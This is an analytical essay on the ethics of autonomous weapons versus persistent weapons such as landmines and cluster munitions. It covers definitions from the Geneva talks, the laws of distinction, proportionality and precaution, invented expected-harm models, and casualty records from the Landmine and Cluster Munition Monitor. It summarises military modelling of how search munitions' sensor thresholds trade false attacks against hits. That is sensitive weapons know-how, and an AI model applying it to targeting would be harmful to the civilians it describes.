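# Autonomous target selection versus lasting danger in the ethics of weapons

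## The two properties and the weapons that have them

Much of the ethics of weapons concerns harm to civilians, which weapons cause for two different reasons. Some strike the wrong person or object because their sensors sort targets badly, and others stay dangerous long after the soldiers who used them have left. Governments have mostly dealt with these problems in separate negotiations. They agreed to limits on landmines in 1980, 1996 and 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008, and for about a decade diplomats have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select their own targets.

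Suppose an army wants to keep enemy tanks out of a valley. It can launch a drone that circles for an hour, compares its camera images with the shape and heat of a tank, and dives on a match. Or it can bury mines that explode under enough weight and still work twenty years later. The drone's software may mistake a farmer's tractor for a tank, but only during that hour, while the mines can explode under either vehicle at any time in those twenty years. The example raises the questions of which weapon does more harm and which is harder to justify.

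### The basic terms

Discrimination is a weapon's ability to strike military targets and spare civilians. It comes in degrees, and it can vary with the kind of target even when the sensors are the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives two examples in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A weapon triggered by the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine is unlikely to fire at a merchant ship. A weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

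A weapon's target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that makes it fire. The profile can be as simple as weight on a plate, or it can combine infrared signature, speed and direction of travel. It describes a type of thing rather than an individual, so the person who activates the weapon does not know which truck or pedestrian will set it off.

Persistence is how long a weapon can still injure someone after soldiers lay, drop or launch it. A shell that works properly is dangerous only until impact. Michael Horowitz, in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), contrasts munitions that loiter for hours with hypothetical ones that could loiter for days. Other weapons remain dangerous for decades. According to the ICRC's *Explosive remnants of war*, tens of millions of remnants still have to be cleared in Laos, although the Indochina Wars ended in 1975. Poland has cleared some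 100 million explosive objects left from the two World Wars.

Active time is narrower than persistence, covering only the period when a weapon is armed and able to fire. A drone with an hour's battery has an active time of one hour, but if it crashes with its warhead intact, it may persist as a danger for years.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives nearly the same definition, as do the ICRC and the US military. The definition works well at the extremes. Horowitz writes that a bomb dropped from a Second World War B-29 is plainly not autonomous and a hunter-killer drone whose algorithms select its targets plainly is, with a "vast and murky gulf" in between. The World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*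 compares weapons to cars, which have taken over braking, lane keeping and parking one task at a time.

The same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether the operator or the weapon selects the particular target. A United States statement for the Geneva talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a target-recognising missile. If an operator picks out a particular tank and fires the missile at it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the identical missile to loiter over an area and find a tank, it is autonomous.

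### Four kinds of weapon

Crossing the two properties gives four combinations.

| | Dangerous for minutes or hours | Dangerous for years |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensors select among possible targets** | *Loitering munition*: an armed drone that circles an area looking for a target and destroys itself in striking it. A *sensor-fuzed submunition* does similar work in seconds, scanning the ground as it falls and firing at a vehicle that matches its profile. | *Sensor mine*: an anti-vehicle mine that fires only when its sensors register something like a tank, and that can remain armed for a long time. |
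| **No selection beyond impact or contact** | *Impact shell*: it explodes where it lands, on whatever is there. | *Pressure mine*: it explodes under sufficient weight, whoever or whatever supplies it. A *dud submunition*, a small bomb from a cluster munition that failed to explode, may go off when someone disturbs it. |

A weapon that selects its own targets can still endanger civilians. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, detects and destroys a certain type of radar, and Horowitz points out that it will do so whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. A weapon can also end up in a different category from the one its designers intended. According to the ICRC's *Cluster munitions*, some cluster munitions scatter hundreds of submunitions over more than 30,000 square metres, roughly four football pitches. Submunitions that explode on landing belong in the same category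 as shells, but large numbers fail to explode and remain a danger, as mines do.

Most public argument compares the drone with the pressure mine. These differ in both properties, so a difference in harm between them cannot show which property caused it. The sensor mine and the shell are more useful comparisons, because each matches the drone on one property and the pressure mine on the other. The sensor mine is also becoming a practical matter. A writer in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, expects anti-vehicle mines and weapon autonomy to feature together in Europe's preparations against Russia, and argues that AI, "if done right", can reduce the risk that such mines pose to civilians.

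### Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon

A pressure mine explodes without a human decision at that moment, so a definition of autonomous weapons based only on the absence of such a decision includes it. The ICRC accepts this and describes mines that explode on contact as "rudimentary autonomous weapons", since they detect a person or object and detonate without human intervention. It also sees users of mines and users of target-seeking drones as being in the same position, because neither can know in advance who or what will trigger the strike, or when.

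The ICRC wants the classification because it helps answer governments that say there is too little evidence of harm from autonomous weapons to justify new rules. In reply, the ICRC has pointed to "victim-activated weapons", whose dangers to civilians are well documented. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of persons. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines uses the same words to define those mines.

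The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. A mine would seem to qualify, but the directive excludes mines and unexploded ordnance. This exclusion is weak evidence that the drafters thought the definition would otherwise cover mines, because the directive also excludes unguided munitions, which nobody takes to select anything. The glossary gives a better reason to think that mines fall outside the definition. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, and a plate that gives way under a load doesn't identify anything.

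Horowitz objects instead to defining the category broadly, and argues that it should contain only weapons that work in ways appreciably different from today's. He notes that if homing munitions count as selecting their targets, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. If contact mines count too, they are older still, since states agreed on rules for automatic submarine contact mines in 1907. A category that broad does little to identify what is new about a drone guided by machine learning.

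The Geneva talks have narrowed the question but not settled it. The expert group's December 2025 draft (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) covered systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, and allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, which follows the talks, recorded concern that the word "identify" would narrow the scope. The Chair tried to address that concern with a clause that keeps a weapon within the definition even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

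AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a text in September 2026. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in a session transcribed by the United Nations that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered wording about a weapon's purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. This helps those who would count mines as autonomous weapons, since it no longer matters that mines' designers did not set out to build a machine that picks targets. The definition leaves open whether a pressure plate "identifies" the person who steps on it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and there is still no agreement on whether the term covers mines.

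The ICRC seems right that a mine fires autonomously, and the Pentagon's glossary seems right that a pressure mine hardly selects its targets. The label matters less than the inference that a mine's casualty record shows what happens when sensors trigger force with no person deciding. A pressure mine's crude target profile or its life of decades could also account for the casualties, so calling it autonomous does not make its record a forecast for drones. The ICRC itself observes that armies have used mines far less restrictively than other autonomous weapons. They mostly aim the others at missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene.

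### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to every weapon in the table. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the three rules that matter most here, and the ICRC holds that they are also customary law.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. That status can lapse, so a civilian vehicle carrying soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does so. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons whose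 effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC reads that last prohibition as covering effects that nobody can control "in time or space", so distinction concerns how long a weapon stays dangerous as well as how it selects targets.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack that the attacker may expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what harm and advantage the commander should have expected at the time of the decision, so a bad outcome does not by itself break the rule. The rule does not require zero civilian harm. For mines and duds, a large question is how far into the future the commander must forecast harm, and the answer depends on which harm was foreseeable.

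The rule of **precautions in attack** requires commanders to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify targets, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible, considering both military and humanitarian factors. In the ICRC's view, a commander may have to forgo an autonomous weapon if another feasible weapon would let a person intervene before the strike. The ICRC also says that a self-deactivation mechanism is not enough on its own to meet the duty.

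All three rules bind people, and they apply while a person can still decide. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, since nobody makes a decision after that, and cites a 1996 protocol on mines under which several of the rules on attacks apply when soldiers lay the mine. On this view, the soldier who launches the drone and the soldier who buries the mine must each judge beforehand every strike that could follow, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That means an hour in one valley for the drone, but it may mean twenty years for the mine, during which the front moves away and the farmers come back.

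### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Horowitz recommends judging autonomous weapons against existing weapons in realistic scenarios. For drones and mines, this means specifying the military purpose first. A Harpy that destroys radars and an anti-personnel mine that guards a trench do different jobs, so comparing their casualty figures doesn't show which weapon an army should have used.

Even with the purpose fixed, the answer depends on the unit of measurement. In an invented example, an army must close a mountain road to enemy vehicles for thirty days. It can keep one drone in the air at all times, which takes 720 launches because each drone flies for an hour. Each launch has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting a civilian. Or it can lay 100 mines, which will hit two civilians over their lifetime. The drones destroy 40 vehicles, and no driver notices them in time to turn back. The mines destroy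 five vehicles, and another 50 turn back at the edge of the minefield.

| Expected civilians hit | Drones | Mines | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| In total | 3.6 | 2 | Drones |
| Per weapon | 0.005 | 0.02 | Mines |
| Per day the road had to be closed | 0.12 | 0.07 | Drones |
| Per vehicle destroyed | 0.09 | 0.4 | Mines |
| Per vehicle destroyed or turned back | 0.09 | 0.04 | Drones |

The ranking changes four times in five rows, although the facts are the same in each. It also depends on those facts. If the minefield lay near a village and hit ten civilians, the mines would rank worse in every row.

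The daily casualty rate should count only the thirty days when closing the road helps the army. Mines that stay live for twenty years cover the road for about 7,300 days, but the army gains nothing from the closure after the thirtieth day, so the remaining days are part of the harm. Dividing two casualties by 7,300 would make the mines look several hundred times safer than the drones.

The law supports measuring total harm for a given purpose. The proportionality rule requires attackers to weigh harm against the advantage gained, and the duty of precaution requires them to consider whether another feasible weapon would achieve the same thing with less harm to civilians. A per-weapon figure is still useful to a government deciding whether to buy or ban a type of weapon, provided that someone also estimates how many an army would need.

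## How selection errors and active time combine into expected harm

The mountain-road example assumed that each drone flight had a 1 in 200 chance of hitting a civilian and that the minefield caused two casualties. An army choosing between the weapons would have to estimate such figures. It could calculate them from three quantities: how often civilians come near the weapon, how often the weapon fires at them, and how long it stays able to fire.

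### Weapons that are dangerous for hours

For a drone, the three quantities multiply:

expected wrongful attacks = encounter rate × false engagement rate × active time

The encounter rate is how often civilians come within the weapon's reach, per hour or per day. The false engagement rate is the share of those encounters in which the weapon fires. If a drone passes two civilian vehicles an hour and its software mistakes one in 400 for a tank, the expected number of wrongful attacks in an hour of flight is 2 × 1/400 × 1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, as in the mountain road example. Halving the encounter rate, the false engagement rate or the active time halves the total, so a poor classifier over an empty valley can do less harm than a good one over a busy road.

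Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology published models of this kind in the early 2000s, for munitions that search an area and attack whatever their software recognises. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) multiplies the density of objects that could fool the software, such as vehicles of the target's size and shape, by the chance that the munition attacks one it encounters. The product is the expected number of false attacks per square kilometre searched. This rate depends on the place as much as on the sensor. It is much lower for a munition looking for a missile launcher in the desert than for one looking for a command van around a highway junction.

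Jacques reports that earlier analyses found the false-attack rate to be the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed. In his example of a munition searching 50 square kilometres for one target, the chance of success drops quickly once the rate passes one false attack per 100 square kilometres. His concern is mainly military, because a munition that can strike only once cannot attack a tank after it has hit a tractor. But he notes that planners can enter civilian vehicles as a separate class of object to estimate collateral damage.

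*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) adds flight time to the same model. In its worked example, a munition searching for one real target meets an average of 25 false targets per flight. With the software set to give the best chance of hitting the real target, the munition attacks about 2.5% of the false ones. Multiplying these gives 0.64 false attacks per flight, but the chance of a false attack is 32%, because the munition can strike only once and may find the real target first. Its chance of hitting the real target is 54%.

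An army can partly choose the false engagement rate. When Kish and colleagues cap the chance of a false attack at 20%, that chance falls by twelve percentage points. The software has to attack less readily to meet the cap, so the chance of hitting the real target also falls, by five points to 48%.

The rate can also change during a flight. Kish and colleagues calculate the best schedule for a munition that can adjust its threshold as it flies. Without a cap, the munition grows steadily less selective, and near the end it attacks anything that resembles a target at all. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. It is optimal because the munition is expendable and achieves nothing if it runs out of fuel without striking. The variable threshold improved on the best constant one by at most 3.4%, so an army that forbade changing the threshold mid-flight would lose little.

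### Weapons that are dangerous for years

Over a few days, the same multiplication works for a mine. Over decades it fails, because a mine can explode only once and nobody knows in advance how long it will stay live. Let L be the daily rate of civilian encounters that set the mine off. Let M be the daily rate at which clearance or decay ends the danger. The chance that the mine ever hits a civilian is then

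L / (L + M)

The formula gives the probability that the civilian arrives before the other ending occurs. That probability is one half if L and M are equal, and one in ten if M is nine times L. L is the encounter rate multiplied by the share of encounters in which the mine fires, and that share is the counterpart of the drone's false engagement rate. For a pressure mine and an adult who steps on it, the share is close to one.

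The formula treats L and M as constant, but both vary. The *Study of the Effects of Aging on Landmines* (2010), from James Madison University's Center for International Stabilization and Recovery, drew on dismantled mines from Cambodia and Jordan and on similar work in the Falkland Islands. It found that most mines are becoming non-functional, at rates that depend on their materials and surroundings, and that decay speeds up considerably once the casing is breached. It also found that projecting lifespans reliably would require far more field data, so any value for M is a rough guess.

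L changes with what people do. Keeley, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, lists three preconditions for an accident: explosives in the ground, a reason for people to use that ground, and risky behaviour there. He points out that incomplete clearance can raise the risk, because people avoid a field they know is mined but will farm one that deminers have declared safe after removing 80% of the mines. Clearance that raises M can therefore also raise L.

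The Falklands show that L can fall close to zero. According to the UK government's *UK Declaration of Completion of implementation of Article 5 of the Convention*, Argentina reported taking about 20,000 anti-personnel and 5,000 anti-vehicle mines to the islands in 1982. The British authorities mapped, marked and fenced the minefields, and since 1989 local law has made it a crime to enter one wilfully. Deminers finished clearing the mines in November 2020. In those 38 years the mines injured no civilians, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Falkland Islands/Malvinas* (2021) confirms. When L is that low, it hardly matters how slowly mines decay. But the islands are unusual because they have few inhabitants, a government able to maintain fences for decades, and some Argentine records of where the mines lay.

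### A minefield against 720 flights

The numbers in this comparison are invented. As on the mountain road, an army has to keep enemy vehicles out for 30 days.

Suppose an army lays 1,000 mines. This scale is realistic, since *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army's Volcano dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. Suppose also that civilians set off each mine at a rate of L = 0.0001 a day. The mines last 20 years on average, so M, the rate at which they stop working, is 1/7,300, or 0.000137 a day. The chance that a given mine hits a civilian is 0.0001 / 0.000237, or about 42%, so the expected number of civilian victims is about 422.

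The army could instead keep one drone overhead for the 30 days, in 720 one-hour flights. Some designs from Jacques's time could fly for about an hour. *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory* (Schulz, 2003) describes a loitering munition meant to cruise for 45 minutes, and uses models like Jacques's to calculate how many targets such weapons would destroy in "persistent area denial", which minefields are also used for. With two civilian encounters per flight and a false engagement rate of 1%, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 720 × 2 × 0.01 = 14.4. Counting one victim per attack, the flights would have more expected victims than the mines only if the false engagement rate exceeded 422 / 1,440, or about 29%.

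The timing of the mine casualties matters more than their total. During the 30 days when the army needs the ground closed, the mines hit only about three civilians, roughly a fifth as many as the drones, and the other 419 casualties come later. The pressure plate is no worse at telling civilians from soldiers in the twentieth year than on the first day, so the excess harm comes from the mines staying active.

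The next case changes only the mines' lifespan. After 30 days, 90% of them self-destruct on a timer. By day 120, self-deactivation, in which a part such as the battery runs out, has left all but 1 in 1,000 of the mines inert. These are the limits that the 1996 protocol on mines sets for some types. The whole field causes 3 expected casualties in the first month, the 100 remaining mines cause 0.9 over the next 90 days, and the single mine that stays active after that adds 0.4. The total is about 4.3, so the flights would have to err in fewer than 0.3% of encounters to cause less harm.

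| Assumption about the 1,000 mines | Civilian victims of the mines | False engagement rate at which the flights do equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean life of 20 years | 422 | 29% |
| Mean life of 5 years | 154 | 11% |
| Mean life of 20 years, but warning signs cut encounters by nine-tenths | 68 | 5% |
| 90% self-destruct at 30 days, and all but 1 in 1,000 are inert at 120 days | 4.3 | 0.3% |

At a false engagement rate of 1%, the drones are the safer weapon in the first three rows and the more dangerous one in the last, although neither weapon's ability to recognise a civilian changes between rows. If the timers work as specified, they cut the minefield's harm by a factor of about a hundred without improving the trigger.

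The third row changes the encounter rate for the mines alone, assuming that warning signs keep people off the minefield but don't stop a drone overhead from seeing them. If the ground were emptier, both weapons would encounter fewer civilians and the comparison would change much less. With a tenth as many civilians, the expected number of victims would be about 0.46 for the field with timers and 1.44 for the flights, and the break-even rate would stay near 0.3%. Assumptions about place tend to affect both weapons alike, at least while the fighting lasts, but assumptions about duration mostly affect the mine, because it is still there when farmers return.

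At a 1% error rate, relaxing two of the model's simplifications does not come close to changing the ranking. If every mine worked for exactly 20 years and then failed, instead of failing at a steady rate, the permanent field would have 518 victims instead of 422. The 29% break-even rate applies if the army replaces each drone as soon as it strikes. Without a replacement, a drone that destroys itself in its first attack cannot make a second mistake in the same hour, and the break-even rate rises to about 44% if encounters come at random. Changing how long the mines stay live, however, can easily change the ranking.

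### Harm outside the formulas

Both formulas count only civilians, but mines also injure the soldiers who lay, cross and remove them. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom* profile lists six military personnel injured by mines or other explosives in the Falklands in 1982 and two more in 1983, mostly while clearing the fields or trying to find their edges. Drones may attack friendly vehicles, which can look much like enemy ones, and so may people. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, reports that 17% of American casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003 came from their own side. It also describes a helicopter crew that took aim at a convoy of women and children, believing it was stopping an attack. Because human operators have a false engagement rate too, the army should compare the drone's rate with what its soldiers would achieve in the same place, not with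 zero.

Mines also deny people the use of land. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (*Landmines and Spatial Development*, 2025) studied Mozambique, which was heavily mined in 1992 and declared mine-free in 2015. They measured economic activity from satellite images of lights at night. Localities grew brighter after clearance but not before it, and places that earlier surveys had wrongly marked as mined did not grow brighter after deminers visited. The benefits spread along reopened roads and railways to places that had never had mines.

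An earlier version of the study by Chiovelli and colleagues, from 2023, estimated that clearance had raised national output by about 3.5% to 5.5%. The indirect effects were twice as large as the direct ones, and clearance repaid its cost only when both were counted. Previous cost-benefit studies had mostly valued lives saved and land released, and reached contradictory results.

This loss can rise as casualties fall. A good fence brings L close to zero by keeping everyone off the land, so a minefield with no victims may be doing its greatest economic damage. The British government described the economic impact in the Falklands as negligible but still committed at least £38 million to clearance. Drones that patrol for 30 days also close fields and roads, but people can return once the flights stop, unless an unexploded warhead remains.

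An army may also use a weapon more often because it is cheap or seems clean. In *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004), Human Rights Watch accepted that a self-destructing mine may be safer than a permanent one, but argued that such mines could in some ways endanger civilians more because armies would scatter them in large numbers. In the invented example, an army would have to lay 98 fields with timers to match the harm of one permanent field. That is a wide margin for a single campaign, but an army that renewed the field every month to hold a static front would reach 98 in about eight years.

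Each drone flight ends within the hour, but at 14.4 wrongful attacks a month, drones flying around the clock would match the permanent minefield's 422 victims in about 29 months. Their active time is the total of all their flights, so constant patrols can make them a lasting danger.

### Errors shared by a whole fleet

The expected total does not show how the errors cluster. Drones of one model run the same software, so if one makes a mistake, the others may make it too. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) warns that every weapon of a type could share a single failure mode. Large numbers might then fail at once and, in the worst case, attack friendly forces, which he calls "mass fratricide".

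Jacques gives a numerical example of correlated errors. A search area contains three kinds of harmless object, which make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the total. A munition wrongly attacks 5% of the first kind, 10% of the second and 20% of the third, so its average error rate is 10%. If one munition mistakes an object for a target, the object is more likely to be of a kind that is easily mistaken for one, and a second munition that meets it errs with a probability of 14.5%. If the first munition correctly passes the object by, the second errs 9.5% of the time. The second munition's average error rate is still 10%, but the chance that both attack the object is 1.45%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

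This weakens the safeguard of having a second munition confirm the target before either strikes. Jacques finds that, in one setting with many false targets, confirmation raises the chance of mission success from 14% to 38%. He assumes in this calculation that the two munitions' errors are independent, but cautions that munitions following the same path should behave much alike. He recommends sending them in from different directions so that they don't all see the object from the same misleading angle.

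The effect can be much stronger when identical software judges identical material. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the errors of language models answering the same 50 forecasting questions. Errors correlated at about 0.68 between copies of one model, and ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Drones flying over different valleys would share fewer errors than forecasters answering the same questions, so 0.68 is closer to a rough upper limit than to an estimate for weapons. There are also commercial and military reasons to use the same software everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021, as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off than a variety of noisier judges would. An army makes the same kind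 of choice when it installs its most accurate classifier in every drone.

Clustered errors can make a very large number of wrongful attacks more likely without changing the expected total. If each encounter in the 720 flights carries a separate 1% risk, the total will almost always be near 14, and the chance of more than 40 wrongful attacks is below one in ten million. Now suppose the software normally errs in 0.5% of encounters, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that something about the campaign, such as a local make of tractor, makes it err in 50.5%. The average false engagement rate is still 1% and the expected total is still 14.4, but the flights would hit about seven civilians in 99 campaigns out of 100 and about 727 in the remaining one. The permanent minefield would hit far fewer than 727 in its whole life.

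A single fault can also affect a whole minefield. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that a bad production batch disabled every timer, the expected number of victims in the field with timers would be about 8.5 instead of 4.3. The harm would come slowly, at about one victim every ten days at first, and deminers could prevent most of it if they reached the field early.

With drones, the chance to intervene depends on how the army launches them. If the drones flew one after another, they would hit about 24 civilians on the first day of the bad campaign, and a commander who noticed could ground the rest the next morning. If the army launched all 720 in the same hour, most of the wrongful attacks could be over before anyone recognised the pattern.

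## What casualty records show about mines and cluster munitions

Those calculations used hypothetical minefields and victims. The main source on real casualties is the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which has reported on mines every year since 1999. The Monitor is the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Cluster Munition Coalition. Both campaigns want to abolish the weapons it reports on, so there is reason to examine how it counts casualties before using its numbers.

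### How the Monitor counts

The Monitor publishes two reports a year. *Landmine Monitor* covers people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants. *Cluster Munition Monitor* covers only cluster munitions, but includes people hit during the attacks. Someone injured by a dud submunition appears in both, so adding the two totals would count some people twice. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the researchers work from governments' treaty reports, questionnaires, news stories and ACLED, a database of violent incidents. They do not enter war zones, and they correct past years as new information arrives.

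Corrections to casualty counts can be large. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026), from June, listed 745 casualties in Myanmar, all from a single UNICEF source. By November the figure was 1,891. Over the same months the world total rose from the "more than 5,000" in Norwegian People's Aid's *New Data Shows Thousands of Civilians Killed and Injured by Landmines* to 6,929, and Myanmar accounted for more than half of the increase.

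The campaigners who compile casualty totals follow rules that mostly push the totals down. Nigeria reported 577 mine casualties for 2025, while the Monitor's preliminary figure was 296. Its researchers would not accept all 577 because airstrikes and artillery had caused a third of the incidents. For 2024 they left out 116 civilian casualties inside Russia that Russian sources attributed to Ukrainian cluster munitions, since no independent source had confirmed them. They also know of about 40 cluster munition attacks in Ukraine that year for which nobody reported whether there were victims.

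### Mines and explosive remnants in 2024 and 2025

The Monitor recorded at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. The 2024 figures below come from ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). The 2025 figures come from the 2026 edition, as reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026).

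| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed or injured | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| Killed | 1,945 | 1,955 |
| Injured | 4,325 | 4,930 |
| Civilians, among victims of known status | 90% | 84% |
| Children, among civilians of known age | 46% | 50% |
| Casualties in Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 |
| Casualties in Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 |

Syria accounts for 587 of the worldwide increase of 650. The count in the rest of the world rose by about 1%.

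The percentages for children are based only on casualties whose ages are known. Researchers knew the ages of about 3,700 of the 5,385 civilian casualties in 2024, and 1,701 of those, or 46%, were children. The share among all civilian casualties would be about the same if the others were of similar ages, but it could be as low as 32% if the others were all adults. The share also varied by country, from 21% to 90% among ten countries in the preliminary data for 2025.

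Improvised mines, which armed groups build themselves and victims set off, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type of device. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, three times as many as in 2020. The remaining 2,662 casualties came from everything else, including anti-vehicle mines and unexploded shells.

A casualty total for mines and cluster munitions is a poor measure of how long they stay dangerous, because it doesn't record how long each one had been in the ground. A Burmese farmer who steps on a mine laid last week counts the same as a Cambodian who steps on one laid decades ago. In Myanmar, the army and its opponents are both laying mines now, and the country has had the most casualties in the world for three years in a row. Those casualties may be due as much to the number of mines as to how long they last.

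### Cluster munitions during and after the attack

The cluster munition record is more useful here because it separates people hit in attacks from people hit by duds afterwards. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) gives 1,063 casualties for 2025, 87% of them civilians. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), a charity that works with survivors, calls this the second-highest annual total since the Monitor began recording. The 2024 total was 314.

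| | Hit in attacks | Hit by remnants | Remnants' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 257 | 57 | 18% |
| World, 2025 | 946 | 117 | 11% |
| Ukraine, February 2022 to end of 2025 | 2,075 | 83 | 4% |
| World, mid-1960s to end of 2024 | 6,024 | 18,791 | 76% |

Where armies now use cluster munitions, most of the recorded victims are hit during the attack itself. On 7 March 2025, Russian forces attacked the Ukrainian town of Dobropillia, killing 11 civilians and injuring 48. UN investigators concluded that a rocket launcher had probably fired cluster munitions, and that these had caused many of the casualties. In Colombia, all the recorded cluster munition victims, 17 dead and 27 injured, come from a single air attack on the town of Santo Domingo in 1998.

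Submunitions that explode on landing are dangerous only for seconds, yet in 2025 they hit about eight times as many people as duds did. A weapon whose danger ends quickly is therefore not necessarily safe for civilians. Much of the harm from cluster munitions comes from spreading explosives over a wide area regardless of who is there. A drone that picks out one vehicle could avoid that kind of harm if it picks the right one.

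Of the 1,063 casualties recorded for 2025, 927 were in Ukraine, and attacks caused 902 of those. In the rest of the world, remnants caused 92 of the 136 casualties, or about two-thirds. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the report's findings, notes that attacks caused casualties in only two countries, Myanmar and Ukraine, while remnants caused them in eight.

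The Monitor also misses some victims of cluster munition remnants. When a report doesn't identify the device, the Monitor counts the casualty under explosive remnants in general, and the Cluster Munition Coalition thinks this may hide dozens or even hundreds of submunition victims each year. If there were 200 such victims in 2025, the remnants' share would be 25% instead of 11%. That is still a minority, but it covers only one year, and Ukraine's duds will go on injuring people after the attacks stop.

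### Sixty years of submunitions in Laos

In the all-time figures, by contrast, remnants caused three-quarters of the recorded casualties. Laos has the highest national total, at 7,812, followed by Syria with 4,489, Iraq with 3,212, Vietnam with 2,135 and Ukraine with 1,308. Between 1965 and 1973 the United States dropped more than 414,000 cluster bombs on Laos, releasing at least 260 million submunitions. Spread evenly from 1965 to 2024, the casualties in Laos would come to about 130 a year.

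In 2024 the Monitor recorded two casualties from cluster munition remnants in Laos. That figure is probably too low, since Laos had at least ten casualties from mines and remnants of all kinds in 2025, but casualties have clearly fallen far below the earlier average. Clearance can't explain the whole fall. Countries in the cluster munition treaty destroyed about 83,000 submunitions and other cluster remnants in 2024, and Laos accounted for most of the land they cleared or surveyed. At that rate, destroying ten million remnants would take about 120 years, and the ICRC's estimate for Laos is above ten million. Some of the fall must come from changes in behaviour, from decay, or from deminers starting with the land that people use most.

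People are still being hurt. Phongsavath Manitong lost an arm and his sight to a submunition at 16, while walking home from school. He now heads a Laotian association of people with disabilities, and he told the Cluster Munition Coalition that farmers and children are still dying more than 50 years after the bombing of Laos.

The 76% figure overstates remnants' share of casualties, because the early attacks are largely missing from the record. Ukraine's 1,173 attack casualties up to the end of 2024 make up about a fifth of all the attack casualties the Monitor has recorded since the mid-1960s. Yet the United States dropped some 380 million submunitions on Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia, and those attacks must have hit far more people than were recorded. The true total of cluster munition casualties, from attacks and remnants together, is uncertain by a factor of several. National estimates add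 up to at least 56,800, more than twice the recorded 24,816. Others have extrapolated to between 86,600 and 100,000, though the Monitor doubts that their samples were representative.

The harm from persistence is not negligible in either the recent or the long-run figures. The recent figures understate it because most of Ukraine's casualties from explosive remnants are still to come, and the long-run figures overstate it.

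### When people come back

In the previous section's model, the encounter rate could change years after an army laid its mines, as it did in Syria. The Assad government fell on 8 December 2024, and many people then went home. Casualties rose by 58% in the following year. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, a co-author of *Landmine Monitor 2026*, called Syria a "post-war crisis" and attributed the figures to returning residents.

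Saloum (2026), in *6 929 victimes des mines et restes de guerre dans le monde*, an article for the Syrian state news agency, reports mines and unexploded munitions in residential areas, farmland, roads and public buildings. Saloum blames the former government for them, as one would expect from the new government's news agency. The article also reports that army engineers have found and dealt with more than 315,000 devices.

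Better reporting may explain part of the increase. Loren Persi, who leads the Monitor's work on cluster munition casualties, said in UN News' *Ukraine records highest toll from cluster munitions for third year running* (2025) that the high numbers in Syria and Yemen emerged only years later. Researchers may now be finding victims in Syria whom they would have missed before. But people do return home when a war ends, and their return could raise casualties even if no one laid new mines.

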